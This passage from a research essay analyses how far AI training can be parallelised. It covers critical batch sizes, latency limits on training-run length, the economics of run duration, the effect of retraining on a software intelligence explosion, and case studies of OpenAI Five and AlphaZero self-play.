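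The three studies of ordinary language models agree that model size matters little and that longer runs can use larger batches on average. They disagree about very long runs. If the critical batch size stops growing at 17 million tokens, then beyond some length every doubling of the data doubles the number of steps. Zhang's formula has no such ceiling and reaches 17 million tokens for runs of 5 to 6 trillion tokens, so the two results conflict mainly for longer runs. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether the growth they measured within a run would produce the power law for whole runs.

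The plateau may partly come from the method. With 2 billion tokens, a branch at 4,096 documents per batch takes only 119 steps, and a branch at 8,192 takes 60. Changing the batch size briefly disturbs training, and the large-batch branches have few steps to recover. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that a longer test might give larger critical batch sizes.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, takes another approach and gives steps and batch size separate terms in a formula for the loss:

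loss ≈ floor + a/N^α + b/M^β + c/K^γ

Here N is the number of weights, M is the batch size in tokens, K is the number of steps, and the other letters are constants fitted to earlier training runs. Increasing the batch size doesn't reduce the term c/K^γ, which shrinks only when the run takes more steps. The fitted floor on the main dataset is close to zero, which is a warning sign because nobody can predict text perfectly. Schaipp thinks the formula may not fully capture the effect of model size.

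The formula also gives the batch size with the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data. Schaipp compares the growth of this batch size with earlier estimates by Bergsma, by Li and colleagues, and by the Chinese company DeepSeek. These are estimates of the best batch size, whereas Zhang's is of the largest efficient one. The table shows the chain length that each estimate implies.

| Estimate | Batch size grows as data to the power | Steps needed for 100 times the data |
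|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, best batch | 0.69 | 4 times as many |
| Li and colleagues, best batch | 0.57 | 7 times as many |
| Schaipp, best batch | 0.57 | 7 times as many |
| Zhang and colleagues, critical batch | 0.47 | 11 to 12 times as many |
| Bergsma and colleagues, best batch | 0.38 | 17 times as many |
| Batch already at a permanent plateau | 0 | 100 times as many |

The range from 4 to 17 is wide enough to matter for any forecast that extrapolates over several orders of magnitude. But every fitted exponent lies between 0 and 1, so all the estimates imply that more data allows more parallelism and also lengthens the chain.

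### Batch-size warmup

If the critical batch size starts small and grows, a run can start with small batches and enlarge them later, which developers call batch-size warmup. Merrill and colleagues tested it by training OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens and then on another 50 billion while the learning rate fell to zero. The warmup run started at 1,024 documents per batch and increased to 2,048 after 168 billion tokens and to 4,096 after 503 billion. Two comparison runs kept the batch fixed at 1,024 and at 4,096.

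| Run | Approximate steps | Final training loss | Loss on answers to test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1,024 documents | 157,000 | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| Warmup from 1,024 to 4,096 | 89,000 | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| Fixed at 4,096 documents | 39,000 | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

Warmup used 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run and ended with a slightly lower training loss, though it did slightly worse on the test questions. But the run with large batches throughout used 75% fewer steps, and its final training loss was only 0.002 higher than that of the small-batch run, well within the 0.01 tolerance that Merrill and colleagues used to define the critical batch size. Most of the reduction in steps therefore seems to come from the small-batch run having used smaller batches than it needed. Warmup mainly protects the model's quality early in the run. The large-batch run looks like the better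 choice for someone who cares only about serial time, unless the gap on test questions turns out to matter.

In theory, varying the batch size during training also brings modest gains. McCandlish and colleagues showed that the best schedule keeps the batch size proportional to the square root of the noise scale. They calculated that this would improve the trade-off for their house-number classifier by about 4%, lowering both steps and examples from 2 times the minimum to 1.98 times. The measured improvement was sometimes larger, but they couldn't tell whether the changing batch size or the accompanying change in learning rate was responsible.

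*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied runs that hold the learning rate constant for most of training, as many developers now do. Small batches needed less data to reach a moderate loss, but large batches needed less to reach a low one. The 2018 trade-off curve rules out this reversal, but its derivation assumes the best learning rate for each batch size, while Zhou and colleagues used the same rate for all of them. The shared rate may explain part of the disagreement, since small batches are noisier and usually need a lower learning rate to settle.

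They also tried a schedule that raised the batch from 2 million tokens to 4, 5 and then 6 million, at intervals of 125 billion tokens. Its training loss stayed below that of a run fixed at 4 million. But over the first 500 billion tokens, the schedule takes about 140,000 steps and the fixed batch takes 125,000, so a schedule can make better use of data without reducing the number of sequential steps.

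### Changing the optimiser

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects how large a batch is worth using. In the 2018 ImageNet tests, the critical batch size was 15,000 images, but other researchers had already trained efficiently with batches of 64,000. McCandlish and colleagues noted that they had not used the latest methods, such as a separate learning rate for each layer.

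Zhang and colleagues tested momentum, which carries part of each weight change over into the next. It clearly reduced the number of steps needed with large batches but made little difference with small ones. They also evaluated a running average of the weights instead of the latest weights, which helped most with large batches. For the 1.2-billion-weight model, the best combination of settings reached the target loss more than 5,000 steps before the second best.

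A more recent method appears to tolerate larger batches than Zhang's formula suggests. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports training runs on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The final loss varied by no more than 0.004 across these runs, while the number of steps fell eightfold, from about 40,000 to 5,000. Zhang's formula gives a critical batch size of about 0.9 million tokens for that much text. But the runs all used one optimiser, so they don't show how much of the difference from Zhang's formula is due to the optimiser.

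These results mean that the minimum number of steps depends on the training method, and a better method may lower it. They don't show that any optimiser can make each step independent of the one before it.

### Training on all the data at every step

The largest possible batch is the whole dataset, which leaves no sampling noise in the gradient on the training data. Training the image classifier that Gwern cited against Byrnes this way took 3,000 steps instead of 117,000, but every image had to be processed 3,000 times. For a benchmark of 50,000 images and small batches of 128, 117,000 steps are about 300 passes through the data, so on those figures the full-batch method takes about 10 times as much computation.

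But an exact gradient is not enough to make training work. McCandlish and colleagues describe a method that computes the true gradient and then moves to the lowest point in that direction. The first few steps reduce the loss a lot, but later steps are tiny and achieve little. The loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, and the weights keep bouncing across the steep directions instead of moving along the shallow ones.

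Language models are poorly suited to full-batch training because developers usually show them each text only once. The fits by Zhang and colleagues give an idea of how inefficient this would be for the 1.2-billion-weight model, which was trained on 25 billion tokens.

| Batch size | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 256 sequences of 512 tokens | 187,500 | 25 billion |
| 8,192 sequences of 512 tokens | 9,200 | 39 billion |
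| The whole text | 3,900 | 96 trillion |

The first row is the actual run, and the other two are calculations from the fitted curve. The batch size in the second row shortens the chain twentyfold with about 60% more computation. Going from there to the full batch would shorten it by a further factor of 2.4, but would take about 2,500 times the computation. Even that estimate assumes the model would learn as much from the thousandth reading of a text as from a new one, which is unlikely. So although full-batch training shows how short the chain can get for an image classifier, it doesn't look like a practical way to speed up language models.

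### What this implies for a million copies

Steinhardt assumed that developers could pool the experience of a million copies with little waste. At his rate of 500 tokens a minute per copy, a million copies would produce 720 billion tokens a day, slightly more than OLMo 1B processed in the warmup experiment. If learning from this experience resembles ordinary training, and OLMo's batch-size plateau of 17 million tokens applies, the copies would produce enough tokens for one batch of that size every two seconds, or about 43,000 training steps a day.

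If they pooled only once an hour, each batch would hold 30 billion tokens, about 1,800 times the plateau, and nearly all of it would be redundant. Steinhardt's assumption is therefore plausible if they pool often, provided the hardware can complete a step every two seconds.

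## How short the largest training runs could be

A million copies would require a gradient step every two seconds, and hardware may not be able to complete steps that quickly. Adding chips makes each step faster, but only up to a point, because the calculations within a step have to happen in order.

### The latency floor

A language model is a stack of layers. The bottom layer transforms the input, the next layer transforms the result, and so on up to the prediction. The training program then works back down the stack to calculate how each weight affected the error. Both passes go through the layers one at a time.

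Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, estimate how long this takes with unlimited chips. In their simplified model, each layer requires two matrix multiplications in sequence on the way up and two on the way down. If the quickest possible multiplication takes t seconds, a model with L layers needs at least 4Lt seconds per step. Training on D tokens in batches of B tokens takes D/B steps, so

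serial time ≥ 4 × L × t × D/B

They timed matrix multiplications on Nvidia's A100 chip and found that even tiny ones took about 4.5 microseconds with standard software. They set t at 9 microseconds because the chips also need a few microseconds to exchange results.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained the 61-layer DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. At the full batch size, training would take about 350,000 steps. Each step through the 61 layers would take at least 2.2 milliseconds, so the whole run would take at least about 13 minutes.

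The shortest possible training time is actually longer, because DeepSeek started with smaller batches and the model's layers involve more sequential operations than the two multiplications in the formula. The table shows how much such assumptions affect the result.

| Assumption for V4-Pro | Steps | Shortest step | Shortest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures, 9 microseconds per multiplication | 350,000 | 2.2 ms | 13 minutes |
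| Ten times as many operations in sequence per layer | 350,000 | 22 ms | 2 hours |
| Batches of 4 million tokens | 8.25 million | 2.2 ms | 5 hours |
| Latency of 0.9 microseconds | 350,000 | 0.22 ms | 77 seconds |

Even with ten times as many operations in sequence, a step could take a small fraction of a second, so latency does not rule out a step every two seconds.

Batch size has a large effect on the floor, and V4-Pro's batches are surprisingly big. They are more than five times OLMo's plateau of 17 million tokens and more than twice the roughly 40 million that Zhang's formula gives for this much text. DeepSeek used a newer optimiser called Muon, which may allow larger batches. The company may also have accepted some wasted computation to finish sooner.

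The minimum time covers only pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek followed pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which a model must finish an answer before it can learn from the result.

### Why runs take months

Actual runs take thousands of times longer than the floor. The research group Epoch AI has collected the training times of notable models, including these.

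| Model | Published | Operations used in training | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

If V4-Pro's training took 90 days, each step lasted about 22 seconds, 10,000 times its floor. Nearly all of that time depends on the amount of computation and the number of chips sharing it. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, and V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for any one token. The full run takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and at that rate one chip would need 154 years.

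| H100 chips, all at full speed | Time to do the work |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56 days |
| 10,000 | 5.6 days |
| 100,000 | 13.5 hours |
| 1 million | 81 minutes |
| 6.3 million | 13 minutes |

In the work-depth bounds, the work W is 154 chip-years and the depth D is 13 minutes. The two limits would be equal only with 6.3 million chips. Real chips run well below full speed, so actual times would be longer at every cluster size.

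Past training runs fit this account. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4, yet its training took five days less. If serial depth had set the length of GPT-4's run, xAI could have trained Grok 3 in less time only by shortening the chain of steps. A simpler explanation is that xAI used more and faster chips.

### Moving data between chips

A cluster's chips start to wait for data long before the cluster reaches the latency floor. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. To stay busy, it has to use each number many times, which in the simplest case requires matrices with about 900 rows and columns. Splitting a job among more chips gives each a smaller piece. Halving all three dimensions of a matrix multiplication cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter.

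Chips can also divide up the layers, like workers on an assembly line. To keep most of the chips from sitting idle, the training program cuts each batch into small pieces and sends them through in sequence. With p stages and m pieces, each chip is idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. With ten stages, the chips are idle 47% of the time if there are ten pieces and 9% if there are 90. But smaller pieces bring back the problem of fetching data, unless the batch is made bigger. Newer schedules can remove almost all the idle time, though they also need many pieces.

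When data movement is the bottleneck, extra chips still speed up training, but less than proportionally. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the share of each chip's capacity in use falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips would then do the work about five times as fast. At the latency floor, extra chips bring no further speedup.

### The largest run that fits into three months

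Erdil and Schneider-Joseph mainly use the latency floor to estimate how large a training run can get if it must finish in three months. They assume 20 tokens of text for every weight, a ratio that earlier research found to make the best use of computation. Doubling the size of a model then doubles the data, which quadruples the computation and, if the batch size stays the same, doubles the number of steps. With 100 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, the latency floor reaches three months at about 440 trillion weights. Training such a model would take 2 × 10³¹ operations, 57,000 times as many as Grok 3 took.

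Training becomes inefficient far below the absolute limit. With H100s, the share of the chips' capacity in use starts to drop substantially at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, 57 times the size of Grok 3's run. If the largest runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year, they would reach this point about three years after the 2024 analysis and the absolute limit after about seven. Funding may limit them first, since a run of 10³⁰ operations would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

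Both limits depend on the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this ratio stays about constant, because they expect the critical batch size to grow only with the sixth root of computation, about as fast as the number of layers. DeepSeek had earlier reported an exponent of 0.33, roughly a cube root. With that exponent, the limits would be far higher, because a larger run allows a larger batch, which in turn allows a still larger run.

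| Growth of batch size with computation | Limit of efficient training in three months | Absolute limit in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth root | 2 × 10²⁸ operations | 2 × 10³¹ operations |
| DeepSeek's estimate | 3 × 10³³ operations | 3 × 10³⁶ operations |

A run at the last of these limits would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard the DeepSeek exponent as rather optimistic. Zhang's exponent of 0.47 for data corresponds to about 0.24 for computation, roughly midway between the two assumptions. A permanent plateau like OLMo's would be worse than either.

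V4-Pro's batches are 24 times the 4 million tokens assumed for the lower limits. The absolute limit grows with the square of the batch size, so this difference alone would raise it more than 500-fold if a model that uses all its weights for every token could learn efficiently from such large batches. V4-Pro uses far fewer of its weights for each token, and it is unclear how much this sparsity increases the useful batch size.

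Better hardware helps less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that anything like present technology could cut latency about tenfold at most, which would raise the absolute limit 100-fold. The developers of Trinity Large, an open model, also see promise in larger batches, and expect that methods which raise the critical batch size without wasting data will translate directly into faster training (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026).

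### The economic ceiling

Developers also have a reason not to let runs get too long. A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start training now, or it can wait and start with better chips and algorithms. Suppose that delay improves the amount of useful training per day at a continuous rate g per year. A run that occupies the last R years before the deadline then achieves an amount proportional to

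R × e^(−gR)

This is largest when R = 1/g. A longer run spends too much time on outdated methods, and a shorter run has too little time to use the improved ones.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips improve 1.35-fold a year at the same price. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 and a best length of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. A run could last longer without technical difficulty, but the developer would do better to start later. This ceiling does not depend on serial depth.

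Epoch's earlier report, *The Longest Training Run*, put the ceiling at about 15 months. Its estimate of hardware progress was almost the same, about 1.32-fold a year, so it must have used a rate of only about 1.7-fold a year for algorithmic progress. The ceiling fell mainly because Epoch now thinks algorithms improve faster, which makes waiting more worthwhile.

Past developers do not seem to have planned their runs this way. A comparison of 95 training runs found that the average run used a chip design that was two and a half years old, and it found no sign of a trade-off between a run's length and the quality of its chips. New chips appear only every year or two, so waiting a few months often doesn't give developers better hardware. Companies can also use their chips for something else once a run ends, so buying them late is less wasteful than the model implies.

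Epoch's researchers replied that the argument still gives a good upper bound of about a year. They agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. That seems a fair defence of the bound, since competition gives companies a reason to train for less time than is optimal in the model. But it means the model does little to explain why most large runs take about three months.

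Epoch found that training times for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that continued, they would reach the ceiling around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. But the training times of individual models make this extrapolation look doubtful. At 1.4-fold a year from GPT-4's 95 days, a leading model in February 2025 would have taken about 180 days, twice as long as Grok 3 took. Epoch's table of training times ends in July 2025 with EXAONE 4.0, a much smaller model that took 133 days, so it doesn't show whether the flagship models of 2026 took longer.

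### Retraining each generation

The length of a run matters more if AI systems take over improving AI. Each generation might find better algorithms that help build the next one sooner. But if developers can use those algorithms only by training a new model from scratch, they can't produce generations faster than they can train them. Three-month runs, done one after another, would allow at most four generations a year, however fast the research went.

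Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines this objection. Davidson first considers the case without retraining. He measures software progress in doublings, each of which lets the same amount of computation achieve twice as much. His central guess is that once AI does all the research, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though he thinks the number could be as low as two or above ten.

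With retraining, each run also has to become half as long every time the pace of progress doubles, or training would take up a growing share of every cycle. Developers can halve the length of a run by using one more software doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace of progress then doubles after every six software doublings instead of five, so Davidson concludes that acceleration takes about 20% longer.

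Suppose a generation starts out with twelve months of research followed by three months of training. The next table applies Davidson's rule to it.

| Software doublings so far | Research | Training | Whole cycle | Efficiency gain left for capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 3 months | 15 months | 1 |
| 6 | 6 months | 6 to 7 weeks | 7.5 months | 32-fold |
| 12 | 3 months | 3 weeks | 3.8 months | 1,024-fold |
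| 18 | 6 to 7 weeks | 11 days | 8 weeks | 32,768-fold |

If every run still took three months, the last cycle would take about four and a half months instead of eight weeks. Research can continue while a model trains, so the delay from retraining is smaller than the table implies.

This works only if training runs that use less computation also take less time. Davidson notes that retraining could slow progress much more if developers cannot run training sufficiently in parallel. The latency floor suggests that runs could become much shorter. Even if V4-Pro's floor were five hours, a 90-day run could halve in length eight times before reaching it. At one halving for every six software doublings, that would take 48 doublings.

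The source of an efficiency gain also affects how short a run can be. An algorithm that learns as much from half the text needs half as many steps at the same batch size, which reduces both the total computation and the minimum training time. If an algorithm only reduces the computation per token, the number of steps stays the same. The same chips then have less computation to do in each step, and data movement could limit speed well before latency does.

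Retraining makes a bigger difference to aggressive forecasts. If the pace of progress would otherwise double with every software doubling, it would instead take two software doublings, because shortening the training runs requires an extra one.

Davidson also built a simple numerical model in which AI suddenly takes over all the research before anyone has shortened the training runs. The model starts when the first such system finishes a 100-day training run. From then on, half the computation goes into finding better algorithms and half into further training. He compared this with a version in which every new algorithm takes effect immediately, then repeated the comparison with a first run of 30 days. The table gives the months until capability in the model becomes infinite, which in reality means until progress reaches some other limit.

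| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In this scenario, retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long, because software is already improving about ten times as fast as today but training runs still take as long as before. Total effective training also takes a long time to grow well beyond the first 100 days' worth. In the 100-day case with three doublings, it is only 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days and 2.5 times after 100.

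The real delay could be even longer, because in this model new training adds to what the system has already learned. A developer who started from scratch would have to replace the old training before gaining anything from the new.

However, Epoch's reasoning about the longest worthwhile run suggests that developers would use runs shorter than 100 days. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the best length would fall from 8.6 months to about six weeks. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also expects efficiency gains to shorten training runs as progress speeds up. The 100-day figure is therefore more plausible for the first generation after a sudden breakthrough than for later ones.

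Some improvements don't require a new training run. Better prompts, better use of tools and more efficient ways of running a model can take effect at once, and fine-tuning an existing model is much quicker than training a new one. Davidson leaves these improvements out of the retraining model. He tentatively concludes that the whole acceleration is unlikely to take less than ten months unless such improvements turn out to be large or training runs have already shrunk to a month or less. Even with shorter runs, research would still take time because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

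## OpenAI Five and learning by self-play

A language model's training text exists before training starts, so developers can spread it over as many chips as they like. But a system that learns a game by playing has to produce its own data, and what it can produce depends on how well it already plays. OpenAI Five's developers could run tens of thousands of games at once, so the system shows how much time parallel play can save.

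OpenAI trained the system from June 2018 to April 2019 to play Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map. The system played a restricted version with 17 of the game's 117 heroes. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

### The training loop

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which between 80,000 and 172,800 ordinary processors ran the games. They sent each moment of play to a pool of graphics chips, which ran the network and returned the heroes' next actions. A second pool of up to 1,536 graphics chips trained the network on random samples of recent play, averaging their gradients into a single step. After every 32 steps the system published a new version of the network, and the games in progress switched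 to it.

The system made a decision, called a timestep, every 0.13 seconds of game time. A 45-minute game contains about 20,000 timesteps, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess. A batch held 1 to 3 million timesteps. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months because the team often restarted or went back to an earlier version. By early April 2019 the network had gone through about 220,000 versions and 7 million gradient steps, or roughly one step every two seconds. The million copies in Steinhardt's forecast would have to pool their experience about that often.

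The developers ran each game at half its normal speed because the same processors could then handle slightly more than twice as many games, which produced slightly more data per hour.

### Why useful games depend on ability

OpenAI Five learned by self-play, meaning the same network controlled both teams. The latest version played itself in 80% of games. In the other 20% it played an older version, so that it would not forget how to beat strategies it no longer met.

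At the start of self-play, both teams act at random, so playing a million games at once produces plenty of data about beating random opponents but hardly any about beating good ones. The next useful opponent appears only when the network has learned to beat the current one. Extra machines can therefore run more games at each stage, but they cannot start the next stage before that learning has happened.

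The choice of older opponents gives some evidence of this. The training program gave each old version a score, lowered the score whenever the current version beat it, and picked high-scoring opponents more often. While the system was improving fast, old versions soon stopped being useful opponents. Later the program chose from many more of them, which Berner and colleagues take as a sign that progress had slowed.

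Training against strong opponents from the start would not solve the problem, because a beginner that loses no matter what it does learns little. The developers had this difficulty with Roshan, a powerful creature that teams can kill for a reward. Early versions were too weak to kill it, and by the time later versions were strong enough, they had learned to avoid it. The developers therefore randomized Roshan's health in each training game, so that it was sometimes low enough for a weak team to kill it and discover the reward.

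Human games can also supply examples that a beginner could not produce. DeepMind's AlphaStar, whose 14-day training run Byrnes used in his estimate, learned StarCraft II with the help of statistics from human replays. It also trained in a league of agents, some of which practised against particular groups of the others. A league gives each agent more varied opponents, but the agent still has to wait for them to improve.

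### Eight times the batch

To measure how much time larger batches saved, Berner and colleagues trained several agents for about a week each. The baseline used batches of 123,000 timesteps. For each larger batch, they added chips to compute the gradients and machines to play games, so a bigger batch contained more experience rather than the same experience used more often. They counted how many versions of the network each run needed to reach set levels of skill.

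OpenAI measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0 and a player rated about 8 points above an opponent wins 80% of games. A hand-written program that could beat beginners scored about 105, and the version that beat Team OG scored 254. An agent trained with batches of 983,000 timesteps, eight times the baseline size, reached 175 about 2.5 times as fast as the baseline. It therefore used about 3.2 times as much experience to reach that score.

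Berner and colleagues had hoped for a linear speedup, in line with the noise-scale theory of McCandlish and colleagues. They give several reasons for caution about the lower figure. The runs covered only early training, and a score of 175 is far below championship level. The baseline batch was an eighth the size of the batch in the team's later full-scale run. The team could not search for the best learning rate at each batch size, so the larger batches may have performed below their potential. The speedup also seemed to grow with skill, as larger batches helped more in reaching 175 than in reaching 100.

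If the trade-off curve from the 2018 theory holds for this stage of training, a 2.5-fold speedup from an eightfold batch implies that even an unlimited batch would have been only about three times as fast as the baseline. The ceiling probably rises later in training, since the theory also predicts that larger batches are useful at harder stages. But nobody has measured this for the progression from competent to superhuman play, which took up most of OpenAI Five's training.

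### Stale and reused experience

A Dota game could take two hours to finish at the speed the developers used. If each update had required complete games played by the latest version of the network, the system could have made only twelve updates a day, or about 2,000 during training instead of 7 million. At first, the developers let updates continue while games ran and collected each game's data at the end. By then the data could be several hours and thousands of gradient steps old, and training on it often made the network worse.

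The cause lies in how the network learned. OpenAI Five used proximal policy optimisation, a common method of reinforcement learning. For each past action, the training program computes A, how much better the result was than expected, and ρ, the probability that the current network would choose the action divided by the probability that the version in the game gave it. The program then changes the weights to increase the average of

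min(ρA, clip(ρ) × A)

where clip(ρ) is ρ kept between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action turned out well and the current network is already more than 1.2 times as likely to choose it, the example has no further effect. The method assumes that the current network still plays much like the one that produced the data.

The developers solved most of the problem by collecting data in segments of 256 timesteps, about half a minute of play. They scored each segment using its rewards, for events such as collecting gold or killing enemies, and the network's estimate of later rewards. This let the system learn from a game long before it ended.

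Berner and colleagues deliberately delayed game data in a queue to test how much its freshness mattered. They measured staleness as the number of model versions published since the one that generated the data. A staleness of about eight versions slowed learning markedly, even though eight versions took only a few minutes in a project that lasted months. In the final system, they aimed for a staleness between zero and one.

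Allowing no staleness at all also slowed training, because machines often had to wait for each other. In a test, the normal system, which played and learned at the same time, reached a TrueSkill of 150 nearly three times as fast in clock time. Both systems needed about the same number of updates, so almost all of the difference was waiting time.

OpenAI also tested whether the network could learn more from each game by training on it repeatedly. They cut the number of machines playing games but kept the same number of chips for learning, so each piece of data was used more often. Using data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. With an eighth of the game machines, each piece was used about six times, and the agent's TrueSkill rating levelled off below 75. Having fewer different games in progress may have caused some of the harm.

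Parallel play suits these conditions well. With tens of thousands of games in progress, the system can fill a batch of 983,000 timesteps, or about 3,800 half-minute segments, with new and varied experience in about two seconds. But it can't build up a store of experience in advance. Running a thousand times as many games would be of little use if the network took the following week to train on them, because most of the data would be out of date by then.

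### The developers' own learning

OpenAI Five's training took ten months partly because the system and the game kept changing, not only because of how fast the agent could learn. The team changed the network, the settings and the set of heroes and items, and the game's publisher released new versions of Dota. More than twenty times, the developers used methods they called surgery to transfer the trained network to a new set-up instead of starting again.

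Berner and colleagues tested how well surgery had worked by training a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final game, network and settings. They give the end date of this run as 12 June 2019 in the main text and 12 July in an appendix. July must be right, because the run began on 18 May and took two months by their account, and its schedule includes a change on day 42.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
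|---|---|---|
| Training time | 180 days over ten months | 55 days |
| Gradient steps | about 7 million | about 1.8 million |
| Timesteps per batch | 1 to 3 million | 1 million |
| Operations used to update the network | 6.7 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games |

Rerun reached a higher level than OpenAI Five with about a fifth of the computation. An agent could learn the game in less than two months once the developers knew how to train it, so they spent most of the ten months working that out. Some of this work had to wait until the agent improved, because certain features of the game matter only to skilled players and the developers could not have tested them on a beginner.

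The order of changes mattered as well. Rerun sometimes got worse when it began to use an item called Divine Rapier, which a hero drops on dying and an enemy can pick up. OpenAI Five did not have this problem, and Berner and colleagues suspect this is because it received the item only after learning to value the team's rewards as much as each hero's own.

Rerun's training could have taken less than 55 days, since it used smaller batches than OpenAI Five did at its largest and its developers describe its schedule of settings as far from optimal. They estimate that training with the baseline batch size would have taken about five months instead of two. Rerun went through roughly 7,000 years of play in those two months. A learner with smaller batches would have needed much less play, so this figure does not mean that Rerun learned thousands of times faster than a single learner would have.

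### Why AlphaZero learned in hours

AlphaZero also learned by self-play, but it needed far less time to master chess, shogi and Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to play games and 64 newer TPUs for training. They trained a separate network from scratch for each of the three games, each for 700,000 gradient steps on batches of 4,096 positions.

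| Game | Program overtaken | Time and steps needed | Whole run | Games played | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, a champion chess program | 4 hours, 300,000 steps | 9 hours | 44 million | 40 ms |
| Shogi | Elmo, a champion shogi program | under 2 hours, 110,000 steps | 12 hours | 24 million | 80 ms |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind program | 8 hours, 165,000 steps | 34 hours | 21 million | 200 ms |

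Running AlphaZero's chess games in parallel sped up play almost in proportion to the number of chips. At 80 moves a game and 40 milliseconds a move, 44 million games would take about four and a half years if played one after another. AlphaZero played them in nine hours on 5,000 chips, more than 4,000 times faster. The gradient steps still ran in sequence, but each took less than a twentieth of a second.

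Rerun took about 150 times as long as AlphaZero's chess run. It needed only about 2.6 times as many gradient steps, but each step took nearly 60 times as long, mainly because AlphaZero could produce the data for each update much faster.

One reason is the length of the games. AlphaZero finished a chess game in about three seconds, so it could wait for the result without the data getting very old. In Dota, the final result came an hour or more after the game began. AlphaZero's runs on the three board games used the same number of updates and the same batch size, but Go took nearly four times as long as chess, probably because each move took five times as long and its games were longer.

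AlphaZero also learned more from each position because it trained on the results of a search. Before every move, it ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the current network. The search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so training adjusted the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network then made the next search stronger. Each training example rated every promising move in a position, whereas in OpenAI Five's training, it had to be inferred from later rewards which of thousands of actions had helped. This is probably a large part of why AlphaZero could use batches of 4,096 positions instead of a million timesteps.

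Search in turn requires a good simulator. AlphaZero had the exact rules and the full board position, so it could calculate the result of any sequence of moves almost instantly. OpenAI Five's simulator was just as accurate because it was the real game, but it ran slowly, and each team could see only part of the map. Nobody has measured how much of AlphaZero's speed came from short games, from search or from the simulator, and the three are hard to separate.

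DeepMind also removed a delay when it developed AlphaZero. In its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win 55% of its games against the previous best before it could generate training data. AlphaZero used the latest network immediately.

The simulations in a search normally run one after another, because the results of earlier ones help determine which moves later ones explore. Some of this sequential work seems avoidable. *TransZero* (2025) modifies MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, so that it explores many continuations at once. On two simple test games, it trained about 11 and 2.5 times as fast as MuZero, with about the same amount of experience.

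AlphaZero's times show how long it took to overtake particular programs, and reaching the highest possible level takes longer. Silver and colleagues note that DeepMind had trained its strongest earlier Go programs for about 100 times as long, and that they did not repeat that longer training with AlphaZero.

### Faster simulators since 2025

Simulators have become far faster since AlphaZero and OpenAI Five. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. After seven days of training on four graphics chips, the agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. The game is much simpler than Dota, so its training time is weak evidence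 of how long Dota would take today.

Their simulator computes 42.8 million turns a second on one chip, about 4,900 times the best speed of its predecessor. Training did not speed up by the same factor, because nearly all the time went on running the network and updating it. Each round of training used 262,144 turns per chip and took about nine seconds, and the simulator needs only about a tenth of a second to produce them. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast simulator would save only about 1%.

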